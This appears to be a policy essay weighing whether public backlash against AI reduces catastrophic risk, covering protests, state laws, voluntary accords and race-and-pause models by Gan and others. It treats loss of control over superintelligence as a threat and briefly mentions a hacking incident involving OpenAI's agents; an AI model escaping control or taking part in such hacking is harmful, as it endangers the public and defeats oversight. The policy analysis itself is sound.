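Fear of extinction alone has not drawn large crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that attracted a couple of hundred people at most. It also cites a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. People may still support action to reduce the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

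Transformer argues that safety advocates should therefore ally with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Alex McCoy of Humans First, the group behind July's data center protests, said Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and the groups that had organized would shape the law. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction can both want a government that is able to tell an AI company to stop.

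### How it might backfire

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued the opposite in September 2025 in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He expects other causes to capture any popular movement for AI safety, because most people would join it over jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, and those causes are easier to campaign on than loss of control. He also expects the movement to get stuck on outdated demands. For example, a demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would be unworkable today. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, which let them move on from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners have no similar way to see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

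Leicht also worries about the experts who now advise governments. Their opponents would blame them for the protesters' worst mistakes, and officials would dismiss genuine public concern if they learned that donors had paid to organize some of it. He prefers narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as young people or artists. McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics". Leicht's predictions seem stronger than his advice, because the data center protests grew mainly out of local complaints and a broad movement would exist even if every safety group stayed away.

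Governments may respond to public anger with rules aimed at the wrong harms. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump had tried to stop states from regulating AI, but by March 2026 he was accepting some regulation on the issues that worried the public most, which are not necessarily the ones that matter for a catastrophe. Making a data center pay for its own power lines doesn't stop a model from helping someone design a virus, but it lets a politician claim to have dealt with AI. Some opponents of AI also believe that superintelligence is a story companies tell to sell their products, so they are unlikely to campaign for rules to control it.

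The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these risks to a wide audience, has listed many ways a campaign to pause AI could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military programs that are exempt from the pause and harder for outsiders to check. If advocates demand a pause and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning. Companies under attack may become defensive and sideline their own safety researchers. Bostrom also thinks a pause driven by general hostility to AI is more likely to become permanent than one officials design for technical reasons. He would consider a permanent pause a great loss because he expects safe superintelligence to cure diseases and reduce other dangers.

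In an interview with GULAN Media (2026), Bostrom said one reason somebody might refuse to consider the interests of digital minds is that doing so could provoke a backlash that slowed or halted AI. He also guessed that more cooperation between states, especially the major powers, would be better.

His worry about secret programs has a precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The treaty may still have made the world safer, because it helped end other countries' programs.

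### What public anger has achieved so far

The best evidence that anger can help is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached senators largely through figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks this opposition worked because it was plainly genuine, and that organized safety protesters contributed little. Fewer senators cared than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to block the laws, voted to remove the measure once it was clearly going to fail.

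The vote left states free to regulate the most capable models. That September, California required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December. Many opponents of the federal measure were concerned about children, musicians or states' rights, but their opposition also protected laws on catastrophic risk, which supports Transformer's argument for a coalition.

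The fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws continued after the vote and Trump's later order against those laws. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state AI laws, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

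AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on September 29. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to hire auditors before the standards are final. It is hard to say how much public anger contributed to the accord, which came five weeks before the midterms but also followed the researchers' warnings and a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents.

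The election is weak evidence about how backlash would affect catastrophic risk. The winners who benefited most from AI as a campaign issue had promised to restrict data centers, and a governor who dislikes data centers may have no interest in testing models for dangerous abilities.

The clearest test of Leicht's fear that extremists would discredit the experts came after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April. Transformer reported that the suspect had posted 34 messages in an online forum run by PauseAI, a protest group, and that PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Safety groups had already begun to distance themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, soon after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him calling burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the words.

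The White House adviser's accusation after the attack did not exclude people who warn of AI catastrophe from the debate. By early October, Cerf described their view as the dominant one. They might have gained more support without the attack, and another attack, especially a fatal one, could hurt their cause much more.

### Who is delayed, and for how long

Much depends on whether a backlash slows careful developers or careless ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a careful developer will finish a very powerful system in 12 months, and a careless rival will finish one in 24. Whoever finishes first can prevent the other from causing a catastrophe, so only the first system matters. The careful developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rival's has a 50% chance. Every six months of extra safety research cuts the careful developer's risk by a quarter.

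| Delay | Who finishes first | Risk if the delay goes to safety research | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careful developer, by 12 months | 20% | 20% |
| 6 months, careful developer only | Careful developer, by 6 months | 15% | 20% |
| 18 months, careful developer only | Careless rival, by 6 months | 50% | 50% |
| 18 months, both | Careful developer, by 12 months | 8% | 20% |

The six-month delay helps only if the careful developer uses it well. If it spends the time fighting lawsuits and looking for land, it loses half its lead and the risk stays the same. An 18-month delay for the careful developer alone greatly increases the risk, whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. The same delay for both developers gives the best outcome in the table.

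Growing computing power can undo some of that benefit. Suppose a rule stops both developers from doing research on stronger models but lets them keep buying chips, and the added chips double their potential research speed every year. After 18 months, research would restart almost three times as fast. The careful developer would need about 5 more months instead of 12, and the rival about 12.5 instead of 24. The lead would shrink from 12 months to about 7, and both would have less time to test each new model. A moratorium on data centers would avoid much of this because it limits the computing power companies can accumulate.

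*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race in more detail. The follower starts six months behind, but about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. By that logic, the careful developer in the illustration might keep its lead through an 18-month delay. Under Gan's assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both sides race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do.

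A 24-month pause by both lowers the figure to 7% if the first to finish can end the danger from the other. If the follower instead continues until it finishes its own system, the figure is 79%, hardly better than racing. Gan also found that some domestic safety rules reduced the leader's own risk but raised the world's, because they slowed the leader near the end, when the follower could draw level with a very capable system.

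Researchers disagree about when a pause would help most. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that returns from a pause with more computing power and gets through the later stages faster, so it spends less time exposed to their dangers. In this model, a 12-month pause lowers risk if it starts early and raises it if it starts after about month 13. This result assumes that the danger of each advance is proportional to its speed, and could change if danger rises faster than speed. Bostrom thinks a short pause is worth most near the end of development, when researchers have the actual system to test. Since nobody can control the timing of public anger, a pause caused by backlash might come at the wrong time under either view.

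An American backlash would mostly slow American companies. Chinese respondents in the Ipsos survey were far more positive about AI, so Chinese companies probably face less pressure at home. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raised this objection to a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The paper replies that countries could adopt a moratorium out of self-interest. A government would not win by building an AI it then lost control of, so both sides have a reason to want an agreement. But in Gan's model, each would still be tempted to advance in secret unless it feared getting caught.

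### If progress outruns politics

A backlash might also come too late to matter. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes about three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those three months. This could all happen between two congressional elections. Voters also react to things they can see, such as layoffs and electric bills, and they might see no such effects if a company kept its best model for its own research.

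But politicians can act before the dangerous period begins. Laws passed now would still apply during a takeoff, and governors have shown that they can pause data centers with a single order. If the dangerous period comes in 2027, however, stopping new data centers this year will hardly affect it, because builders have already started on most of those due in 2027. The outcome would depend more on whether officials already had the legal power to inspect AI companies and enough experts to do it.

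### How unrest could damage AI governance

Unrest could weaken the governments that would have to prevent a catastrophe. In February 2022, after truckers protesting against Covid rules had blocked central Ottawa for weeks, Canada's government invoked emergency powers, and banks froze some protesters' accounts. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had not met the legal conditions for using those powers. Emergency powers could be useful against a dangerous AI system, which a government might have only days to shut down. But a government that feared its citizens might use the same powers to deploy AI for surveillance and policing, and exempt those systems from safety rules. Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest without needing emergency powers.

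Threats can also drive out the people who enforce the rules. By December 2020, the Associated Press and Kaiser Health News had counted at least 181 state and local public health leaders who resigned, retired or lost their jobs since April, many of them amid harassment over Covid restrictions. Far fewer officials know how to evaluate a frontier AI model, so losing even a few dozen could leave an agency unable to do its work.

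Polarization makes policy less stable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If the parties grow further apart on AI, each new president may undo the last one's AI rules, which would give companies little reason to invest in complying with them.

Abrupt reversals would do even more damage to international agreements. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. China would have little reason to pause its most advanced AI projects in return for an American promise that might last only until the next election.

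Even a stable government would find such a pause hard to maintain. Gan calculates how long two countries would keep to one if each had to pay for monitoring the other. As computing power grows, a cheater can catch up faster, so inspectors have to find violations sooner, which costs more. In his example, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. His model doesn't include unrest, but monitoring would cost more for a government that had to protect inspectors from angry crowds or whose legislature kept cutting their budget.
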